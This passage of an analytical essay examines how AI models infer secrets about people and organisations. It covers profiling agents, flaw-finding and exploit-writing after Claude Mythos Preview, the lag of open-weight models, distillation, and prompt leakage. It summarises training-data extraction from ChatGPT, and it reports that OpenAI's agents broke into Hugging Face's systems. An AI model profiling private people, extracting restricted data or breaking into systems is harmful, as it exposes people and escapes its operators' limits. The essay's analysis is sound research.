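Chen and colleagues compared their profiling agent with human experts who researched the same 30 computer scientists. The experts spent about 18 minutes on each person and found an average of 15 facts, all correct. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent took 21 minutes and found 96 facts, of which 93% were correct, for less than $3 a person. With GPT-4o, it took about five minutes and found 70 facts with similar accuracy, but it refused 30% of the requests. The price is for the slower Gemini version, although the paper's abstract lists it together with over 90% accuracy and a time of under ten minutes.

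The larger profiles also contain more mistakes. At 93% accuracy, about seven of 96 facts are false, and the agent running on GPT-4.1 produced about 21 false statements per person, while the human experts made none. The experts may also have recorded only what seemed worthwhile, so finding six times as many facts doesn't mean the agent learned six times as much of value.

In a second study, 30 volunteers with more varied jobs checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of the facts. For one volunteer, the agent found a social media account about a hobby. The posts came from cafés near the volunteer's workplace on weekdays and from another city at weekends, and included visits to expensive restaurants. From these the agent inferred the weekly journey between the cities, the location of the family's home and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was. No single post stated any of this, but the volunteer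 confirmed it. Chen and colleagues present this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such inferences succeed.

### Was cost the protection?

Like Anthropic, Lermen and colleagues think cost was the main protection. They base this on their system for identifying people who write under a pseudonym, which uses the same clues a skilled investigator would notice.

Chen and colleagues' human experts found 15 facts in 18 minutes. At $30 an hour, that work would cost about $9, or roughly 60 cents per fact, while the study's agent found correct facts for about 3 cents each. But this is the only one of these studies that timed people doing the task. Anthropic estimated that a person would need two and a half hours to read its median set of posts, and Lermen and colleagues say only that an investigator might need hours.

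The work of reading what people wrote used to protect them, since computing was already cheap. The method adapted from the Netflix attack costs very little to run, but it needs structured data such as ratings or job titles, and it identified almost nobody. Language models did better because they can use what people write in ordinary sentences.

Cost was only part of the protection. The models in the home-finding test cost little to run compared with an analyst, yet for 92% of the users, no model reliably placed the person within a kilometre. The restrictions on searching may explain some of those failures, but a week of posts often contains no clue to where somebody lives. With photographs, the best models also appear to do something few analysts could, so the change there is partly in ability as well as cost.

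Some of the work has also moved from finding answers to checking them. Chen and colleagues limited their main experiment to 30 people because verifying thousands of facts by hand took so much effort. An advertiser can ignore a few errors in each profile, but a police force or an army has to check the facts or accept the mistakes.

People who want to find others already use these tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. The surveillance cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not the more capable Mythos class.

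Anthropic also applies its claim about cost to programmes and facilities, but that part remains untested. All three of its search and identification tests involved individuals or their photographs, and none required a model to find a hidden laboratory or work out what a government department was building.

### The missing test on real secrets

None of these studies asked a model to infer a real state or company secret from public sources and then checked the answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, a volunteer confirmed a secret, but it belonged to a private person. Al Ameen's study involved company secrets, but he had invented the companies.

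Anthropic's misuse report describes a group that used Claude throughout its operations and that the company links to Russian espionage. Anthropic reports that the group stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. The group learned how the system worked, which suppliers the drone's maker depended on and details of an unannounced product. Someone could easily mistake this theft for inference from public data, because a company might fear revealing these kinds of secret through its job adverts and filings.

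Models will probably score lower on organisations' secrets than on people's identities. Lermen and colleagues' matching system chose from a list of 89,000 accounts that always included the right one. Nobody has a list of a company's possible plans, or even a shortlist like Alchian's. People also reveal a lot about themselves without thinking, while armies and companies employ staff to review what they publish and can put out misleading information. Anthropic's linking test was harder even when the fictional people in it were merely careful.

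Other differences favour the attacker. An organisation can't review what its suppliers and former employees publish about it. A rival state would spend far more than $4 on a military secret, and could pay experts to check the model's best guesses. The scores on people therefore give little idea of how often a model would succeed against an organisation, which could be more or less often than those scores suggest.

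Researchers could test this with company secrets that later became public. They could choose takeovers announced after a model's training data ended, give the model only documents from before the announcement, and ask which companies were about to be bought. They would have to include companies that nobody bought, so that a model could not score well by always predicting a deal. State secrets are harder to use because governments often release them only decades later. By then, historians have written about the subject, and a model may remember the answer.

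A government could avoid that problem by testing models on secrets it still keeps, as the CIA did with the Yale historians. It would have little reason to publish the results, so the lack of a public test is weak evidence about what governments already know.

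## What keeping a model or its weights secret achieves

Withholding a model can give its holder a head start, but it can't stop other people from inferring the same secret from public sources. The value of the head start depends on how long it lasts and what the holder can do in that time.

### How long a conclusion stays unknown

Suppose that n searchers are looking for the same conclusion, that they work independently, and that each finds it at a constant rate λ per year. The probability that nobody has found it after t years is

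P(still unknown at t) = e^(−nλt)

The formula comes from dividing the time into very short steps. In a step of length dt, each searcher succeeds with probability λdt, so the probability that all n fail is about 1 − nλdt. Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps up to time t gives the exponential. A single searcher's chance of success within a year is 1 − e^(−λ), so a 10% yearly chance means a λ of about 0.105.

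| Searchers, each with a 10% yearly chance | Still unknown after a year | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 6.6 years |
| 5 | 59% | 16 months |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7 weeks |

If the searchers differ, the sum of their rates replaces nλ, so one well-equipped intelligence service can matter more than hundreds of amateurs.

Withholding a model makes people who lack it less likely to infer the secret in a given period. As an invented example, suppose fifty searchers work independently, and each has a 10% chance per year of inferring the secret with the model and a 1% chance without it. If they all have the model from the start, the probability that the secret is still unknown after six months is 7%. If they have to wait six months for a comparable model, that probability is 78%. By the end of the year, the delay has raised the probability only from 0.5% to 6%. A short delay can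 therefore be valuable to someone who needs six months of secrecy, but it is nearly worthless to someone who needs years.

### When searchers share models and questions

Real searchers aren't independent. Fifty people who give the same documents to the same model will tend to succeed or fail together, so they count as fewer than fifty independent searchers.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured how far this happens with software flaws. They work for AISLE, which uses AI models to find such flaws. They gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 flaws that AISLE's system had found in eight open-source projects, without saying what was wrong. Each model made four attempts. When the models also had a generated summary of the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and none found 11 others. If the models had succeeded independently of each other, we would expect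 fewer than one flaw in either group.

The formula is therefore too pessimistic about some secrets and too optimistic about others. Suppose half of a set of secrets can't be inferred from the public record, and each searcher has a 20% chance per year of inferring each of the others. The average chance is still 10%. After fifty searchers have worked for a year, the secrets that can be inferred almost certainly have been, but the other half remain unknown, compared with the 0.5% given by the formula.

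Running the same model several times finds more flaws than running it once. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed that flaw in at least one of its four attempts. Using different models helps a little more. One attempt by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best model alone.

Searchers also tend to ask the same questions at the same time. After Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found an old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, AISLE searched the same code and found three more, its founder, Stanislav Fort, writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. An announcement that there is something to find can start a search even without details, much as knowing that a bomb was possible helped the Livermore physicists.

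### How often people rediscover software flaws

Software provides the best data on rediscovery, because public databases record who reported a flaw and when. The data matter most for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about. Two studies published in 2017, before AI models could find flaws, reached quite different estimates. Ablon and Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined about 4,300 flaws and put the figure at 15% to 20% within a year. The estimates probably differ partly because *Taking Stock* covered browsers and phone software, which many people search for flaws, while RAND studied flaws that somebody had managed to keep private.

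These rates already cover all outside searchers combined. If they stayed constant, half the flaws would still be unknown to outsiders after about 12 years at RAND's rate, and after three or four years at the higher rates. In that case, keeping a flaw secret could give a head start of years.

No comparable yearly rate exists for 2026, and *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) still cites RAND's rate. The preprint, from NIST and two universities, reviews AI's ability to find and repair software flaws and compares this with public records. AI agents did most of the reading, and two authors checked the resulting timeline.

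Many more people now seem to be searching for flaws. Between January and October 2026, public databases credited 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never had one before. If each finder's rate had stayed the same, that increase alone would raise a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7% to about 14%. Published flaws rose from 39,638 to 89,749. Where the age of the faulty code is known, finders reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October as in 2025. Few records include the tool used to find a flaw, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI.

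There are also direct signs of faster rediscovery. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, within six weeks. Attackers tried to use it before the agreed publication date. Lbath and colleagues add that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as public. The maintainers evidently expect someone else's model to find the same flaw soon.

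### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and offered it only to selected partners. The release is a natural test of keeping a model secret, because much of the code was public and had contained the flaws for years, and the model was the main thing Anthropic withheld.

Finding flaws in a program from its code is easier than inferring most secrets about organisations. The code fully determines the flaws, so it always contains enough information to find them, and a searcher can often confirm a suspected flaw by running the program. A rival trying to infer a company's plans has no guarantee that the public record contains enough information, and no comparable way to test a guess.

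Anthropic's claims about the flaws have held up fairly well. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms checked 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6%. The dispute is over whether anyone needed Mythos Preview to find them.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that much of the work did not need Mythos. He gave eight cheaper models just the function (a short section of the program) containing the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured in its announcement, explained where the function's input came from, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

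Most of the models also reported a flaw when there wasn't one, which weakens the result. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave seven models the repaired version of the function. Only one was right in all three of its runs, and the seven models together wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs. If a model gives the same warning about faulty and repaired code, the warning is not evidence of a flaw.

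The models' results differed on a subtler flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. One of the cheap models explained it fully, while another called the code robust. Fort describes his results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they had to search a whole program.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep gave less help to five models: three leading closed ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, and two cheaper ones, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model had eight attempts at the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw and eight at the file containing the OpenBSD flaw. Semgrep concluded that none of them found either flaw "without extremely revealing hints".

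The results in Semgrep's tables are milder than its headline. GPT-5.4 identified the faulty FreeBSD function and part of what was wrong with it in two of eight attempts when given the whole file. When given only that function, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did so every time. They did not get the top score because they left out some details of the flaw.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Fort mostly tested whether a model can recognize what is wrong with code that someone has already picked out. Discovering a flaw also requires choosing where to look and rejecting many suspicious but harmless candidates. Semgrep's whole-file test came closer to discovery, although someone still had to choose the file.

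David and Gervais (2026), of University College London, report a more independent check in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, along with tools for searching those files, and ran each model three times per flaw. A successful answer had to give the location, the cause, the trigger and a plausible effect. Only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 produced five of the successes, a Claude model produced one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 produced none. The models usually settled on other suspicious code early in the attempt.

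The four tests that included the FreeBSD flaw show how much the result depends on what the models received:

| Test | What the models received | Correct on the FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function and an explanation of its input | 8 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | The faulty function | 31 of 32 attempts by four models |
| David and Gervais | The faulty files and search tools | 4 of 9 attempts |
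| Semgrep | The whole file | 2 of 40 attempts |

The table leaves out DeepSeek's attempts at the single function, because Semgrep gives inconsistent totals for them. The standards for a correct answer also varied, so only large differences in the results mean much. David and Gervais probably understate what Claude could do in May 2026, because the model they label Claude Opus 4.7 has the identifier of Claude Opus 4, which was released a year earlier.

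AISLE's later benchmark produced much better results than David and Gervais's, though its models also received the faulty files. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws. The type of software may partly explain the difference. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but 31% of those in C, the language of all six flaws that David and Gervais used. AISLE's system had also originally found all 95 flaws, so the benchmark may favour flaws that suit this kind of tool.

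Both companies gain from their conclusions. AISLE sells a system built around ordinary models, and Fort concludes that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells tools that scan code using fixed rules, and found that models did better when such tools first picked out the places to examine. Anthropic sells access to the models. All three may be right about what they measured, but a system that selects the right function can turn Semgrep's hard test into Fort's easy one. If so, outsiders need both a good model and a good way to narrow the search, and they can build the search method without access to Mythos.

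Finding new flaws is better evidence of ability than finding known ones again. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AI agents could find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help. In April 2026, the month of the announcement, the makers of Chrome confirmed flaws found by an agent running on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Mythos Preview stood out for reliably finding flaws in code that experts had examined for years.

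The clearest case of rediscovery involves OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. OpenSSL's security release of 7 April 2026 credited both AISLE and Anthropic with finding the same flaw. Fort says AISLE had reported the flaw and written the fix 63 days earlier. His wording leaves it unclear whether he is counting to Anthropic's report or to the release, and if to the release, the two reports may have been closer together. Either way, two organisations found a flaw in heavily examined code within about two months of each other, and Anthropic, the company with the restricted model, was second. The release credited AISLE with four other flaws and Anthropic with no others, so most of AISLE's findings there had no known second finder.

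### The advantage in building attacks

Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns against confusing this skill with finding flaws. Anthropic asked two models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits. Fort accepts that writing exploits is what sets Mythos Preview apart.

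It was also one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to combine steps into complete attacks. The tests with cheap models hardly measured this skill, so critics who show that other models can find the same flaws have not shown that the restriction was pointless.

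But the lead in exploits did not last long either. In August 2026, four months after Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to partners, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In Anthropic's own comparison, which Lbath and colleagues report, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview before announcing it, so its own head start was somewhat longer than four months.

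### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured this lag for cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI has measured it on its general capability index, and for cyber skills alone in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

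| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber skills, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | First documented expert-level discovery in real software | About 14 months |

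The last figure is an upper bound, because people may have used open-weight models this way before anyone documented it.

AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months. The later lags in the table are no shorter than AISI's, so there is no sign in them that the lag has kept shrinking, though each group measured something different.

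A model that lags by only months can also be much less skilled. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. On a simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show a similar pattern. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but it scored 54.4% on a test of building exploits, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

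Meanwhile, the closed models keep improving. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that by December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulation in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test.

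For someone with a secret, the date when open-weight models become good enough to infer it matters more than how far those models trail the newest closed model. A conclusion that required a model as skilled as Mythos Preview in April may have been within reach of a freely downloadable model in August, no matter how far closed models had advanced by then. Advances in closed models give the people who can use them a new head start, but on harder conclusions.

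The cyber figures all cover one kind of task, and AISI warns that they are not evidence about other capabilities. Nobody has measured the lag for inferring organisations' secrets. On Anthropic's location tests, the gap was narrow for social media posts and, by some measures, wide for photographs.

### Distillation and stolen weights

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model can then acquire methods that the stronger model's developer spent a lot of money finding. This requires access to the answers but not to the weights, so a company that sells answers is exposed to distillation even if it keeps its weights secret. It can block suspicious accounts or hide the model's written reasoning, but paying customers still have to see some output. Restricting access to a few trusted users protects the model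 better, and not disclosing it at all is safer still.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling from Anthropic. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's poor results on exploits fit the accusation. That would make sense if the public models Kimi learned from refuse most requests for exploits, because their answers would contain few examples to copy. But the results are only weak evidence of distillation, because they would look much the same if Moonshot had put less effort into that skill.

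GLM-5.3's exploit score was close to Mythos Preview's after four months, though Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to partners. This suggests that restricting access to a model's answers has a limited effect. Z.ai says the skill emerged during the later stages of training. A developer can't assume that others can catch up only through distillation.

Theft shortens a head start more abruptly than distillation, which takes time and usually produces a weaker copy. A thief who takes the weights has the original model. If the thief is a rival state that keeps the theft quiet, one more party can use the model to search for secrets, and the owner may keep planning as if it still had its lead. If the thief publishes the weights, everyone gains the model. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. RAND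 has proposed security levels for preventing such losses, but even perfect security would preserve a lead only until competitors built comparable models themselves.

### Is the head start worth having?

In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett argues that protecting weights will become less important as models improve. He compares weights to the source code of Unix, an operating system that AT&T licensed to universities under strict conditions. Researchers needed the code and copied it anyway. From about 1995, the free alternative Linux was good enough to replace Unix for most purposes, and Unix became a commodity. Muffett concludes that a company does better to give its work away and innovate quickly than to rely on secrecy or regulation.

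The comparison supports his view that such leads don't last. But by his own dates, the control of Unix lasted about twenty years, which would be a very long head start in AI. He is also mainly concerned with which companies and countries will lead the industry. Keeping its weights secret could make a developer lose that contest and still delay people who would use the model for attacks.

AISI defends the delay on those grounds. It acknowledges that open-weight models have benefits, including privacy, lower cost and safety research. But a developer can't withdraw weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards. The delay therefore gives defenders with access to the best closed models a short time to prepare before others have similar models without safeguards.

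A four-month lead is short compared with how long repairs take. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 flaws reported through a programme that gives software makers 120 days to publish a repair. The median time to publish one was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, so the lead is barely long enough to repair a typical flaw. Users then have to install the repair, and large organisations can take more than six months to install it on 90% of their machines. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview could write browser exploits from published repairs within hours, and GLM-5.3 has developed attacks on Firefox from public information.

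Most of the flaws Anthropic reported were still unfixed in November 2026. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed and 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly. Some of these reports were recent, but open-weight models with comparable skills had been available since August. Companies that searched their own code did better. Three reported publishing many times more repairs than before, and the number of flaws that software makers disclosed in their own products rose 2.8-fold in a year. A head start seems to help most when whoever finds a flaw can also fix it.

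Public records don't yet show that attackers have gained much. For flaws that attackers used soon after disclosure, the median time between the public record and the US government listing an attack has stayed between two and five days since 2022. Lbath and colleagues say that defenders may have kept pace, or attackers may not yet be using these models widely. This may be changing. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says that the risks started to materialise in October with a wave of critical flaws known as "Black October", and that emergency response teams were under strain.

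Some critics accept that delay is useful but doubt that restricting American models causes much delay. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the security researcher Niels Provos and the former export-control official Saif Khan have both argued that such restrictions don't slow the spread of the technology without a plan for comparable open models from rival countries. The article cites GLM-5.2 as evidence that the strategy had already failed, but this was premature, because CAISI found that model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 made the argument stronger two months later.

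Restrictions also keep the best tools from some defenders. Fort reports that a US government directive suspended access to Mythos for foreign nationals around the world, and says organisations should not depend on a model that another government can switch off. Open-weight models avoid that problem. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, another expert quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its methods within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

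## What secrecy can still protect

The head start from a secret model ends when a rival gets a comparable one. Even then, the rival can't get information that isn't in the public record. It can't read unpublished documents, see what an analyst is asking, or make an official confirm a guess. It may also know how something works and still be unable to build it.

### Models trained on private data

Competitors can gather much of the public text that a developer uses to train a model. If the developer also trains it on classified or proprietary documents, the weights may hold facts that no public source contains, and a rival with an equally capable model and the whole public record may be unable to reach the same conclusions. Withholding such a model protects the documents as well as the method, and better open-weight models don't erode that protection.

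Selling the model's answers can reveal some of the documents it was trained on. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text word for word. They could recognise the passages because the same text was online. A spy who questioned a model trained on secret files would have no copy to check against, so could not easily tell a real report from an invented one. Intelligence agencies have known about the general risk for years. In 2022 Neal Ziring of the US National Security Agency warned that attackers might query a model "in a mathematically guided fashion" to extract facts about its training data, according to SC Media's *Leaky chatbots*.

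The US military may soon have models of this kind. In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. At the time, models on classified networks could read secret documents but were not trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the companies would train a copy of the model in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon planned to test the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

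Later announcements don't establish that training on secrets has begun. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to run their models on classified networks, as Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. By September it had early deployments of models tuned for military use, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But running a model doesn't change its weights, and a company can use unclassified manuals to tune one for military work.

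The Pentagon would also have to keep secrets from its own staff. A clearance does not entitle anyone to read everything at that level, and agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. A model's weights have no such divisions. If a company trains one model on both an informant's reports and supply records, a supply officer might ask a routine question and get an answer that draws on the reports. The leak might go unnoticed, because a model can use a fact without quoting it.

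Training a separate model for each group of readers would prevent this, but the number of models grows quickly. A person could be cleared for any of 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n compartments, so ten compartments could require 1,023 models.

Retrieval with access controls avoids most of the problem. The agency keeps its documents in a database and labels each one with who may read it. When somebody asks a question, the software checks that person's permissions, searches only the documents they may read, and puts the best matches in the model's prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the agency can withdraw a document, or a person's access to it, without retraining anything. The software has to check permissions before it searches, because if restricted documents were in the prompt, a persistent user might get the model to reveal them even if it had been instructed not to.

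Companies already sell secure ways to use models on confidential data. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage supplies thousands of Defense Department teams, told Fortune (2026) that the market was probably worth $2 billion, though he stands to gain if it looks large.

Retrieval also has drawbacks. The model processes only a few documents at a time, so it may miss a pattern spread thinly over thousands of reports that training might have picked up. Permissions are also checked one document at a time, so the mosaic problem arises inside a classified network too. A user allowed to read each of ten documents can ask for the conclusion that follows from all ten, even if the agency would classify that conclusion more highly.

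### What a question reveals

A question can be secret even when every document relevant to it is public. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. Although they had withheld their results, he concluded from the gap in the journals that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin.

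Searches can reveal the same thing more directly. If a competitor of Brightwater, the fictional sensor company, searches for planning notices in Hull that mention water tanks, anyone who sees the search can tell what the competitor suspects. An agent's searches reveal more than a person's because the agent bases each query on what it has found so far. A log of its work therefore contains the target, the evidence and the emerging conclusion.

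In November 2026, *The New York Times* reported that hackers had broken into a system that US intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. The report, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* by Volz, Pager and Barnes, relies mainly on unnamed officials and others familiar with the matter. Other outlets added details over the next few days, but the most important facts have still not been reported.

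| | Reported | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | The CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Whether others lost information |
| Material | Some unclassified information, and nothing classified | What the hackers saw, and whether they copied it |
| Analysts' searches and notes | Nothing | Whether the hackers could read any |
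| Attacker | Early signs point to China | Who it was, and whether a government was involved |

The third row matters most here. Public web pages would be of little use to a foreign intelligence service, which can collect them itself, though the system may also have held revealing data bought from brokers. Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) points out that search histories, saved queries and analysts' notes could show what the agencies were tracking, but no report has confirmed that these were exposed. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* reports that Ben Bernstein, an adviser at the security company Huntress, said analysts' searches could reveal the agencies' blind spots as well as their priorities. A rival that knew about those blind spots could use them to hide its activities.

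Such a system is also hard to protect. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) explains that agencies generally keep their classified computers off the internet, but analysts have to connect to public websites to study them. Questions about public data therefore pass through some of the agencies' more exposed computers.

Questions sent to commercial AI services can leak as well. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test by the security company Dragos, where Moore is chief research officer. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets, such as passwords and web links, to AI services. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, Dragos knew that someone had read that prompt or a copy of it.

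Dragos concluded that attackers were stealing prompts from three companies that host AI models. None of them knew until Dragos told them, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026). In the largest case, the attackers took every test request sent to one host during several short periods in late October. Some of those requests had failed before reaching a model, which suggests that the attackers copied them as they arrived. At the other two hosts, some of the stolen prompts carried a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the host from storing them. The setting can't protect a prompt that an attacker copies before the host would have stored it.

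Other leaks didn't require a break-in. Resellers on one marketplace for AI services logged the prompts that passed through their systems. A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those with privacy settings on. In one case, somebody posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy.

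Dragos sells security services, and outsiders can't check its findings because it has not named the hosts. But it is hard to explain how anyone could have used the planted secrets without seeing the prompts. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many hosts, has since removed three hosts, also without naming them. It says nobody breached its own systems, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

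The test probably missed the kind of theft that would worry an intelligence analyst most, because it detected only people who tried a password or opened a link. The thieves at the three hosts wanted access to cloud computing accounts, so they tried the keys and were detected. Someone who wanted to know what customers were asking could have read the prompts without doing any of these things.

An organisation can keep its prompts from AI companies by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But if it gives that model a search tool, the search engine and the websites still receive part of the question.

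### An answer without confirmation

An inferred answer is usually only probable, and how much that matters depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a rival gains G by acting on a correct answer and loses L by acting on a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, acting pays on average when

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

Refusing to confirm an answer can stop an air force from acting on it but does little to stop an investor, because the air force needs to be more certain that the answer is right. An investor who would gain as much as they might lose needs the answer to be just over 50% likely to be right. An air force that considers bombing the wrong building nine times as bad as bombing the right one is good needs it to be more than 90% likely.

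A refusal to answer can itself give the answer away. If an agency says "we have no such records" whenever that is true, and declines to answer only when it has some, then declining confirms that the records exist. The CIA faced this problem after it used a ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the agency's attempts to persuade the press not to report the story. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, an answer lawyers now call a Glomar response. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), an appeals court allowed for this kind of answer but told the agency to justify it publicly in as much detail as possible.

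A Glomar response hides whether records exist only if the agency also gives it when there are none. Suppose an agency gives it every time it has records and a quarter of the time when it has none. By Bayes's rule, each response multiplies the odds that records exist by four. If the agency always gives the same response, the odds don't change.

An agency loses the right to give a Glomar response once it has officially acknowledged that the records exist. The usual test for official acknowledgment, from *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), requires that the requested information be as specific as what is already public, match it, and have become public through an official and documented disclosure. A newspaper's report does not meet the last condition, however accurate it is, and neither would a model's inference.

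Judges had explained the reason in *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby* (1975), an earlier case about a book by a former CIA officer. They distinguished a reporter's guess from a statement by "one in a position to know of it officially".

The Supreme Court applied this reasoning broadly in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already concluded, partly from flight records, that the CIA had held him there. The Supreme Court still let the government block the testimony, because the contractors had worked so closely with the CIA that their testimony would amount to confirmation by the agency itself. It accepted that such confirmation, even if it told no one anything new, could damage relations with foreign intelligence services,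 which rely on the CIA to keep its promises of secrecy.

Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that the prison's location was no longer secret and suggested that the government wanted to avoid further embarrassment. His dissent points to a real drawback of the doctrine, which can protect officials from having to answer for something everyone already believes. Courts do limit official secrecy. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. CIA* (2013), an appeals court rejected a Glomar response about drone strikes because the president and other senior officials had already discussed them publicly.

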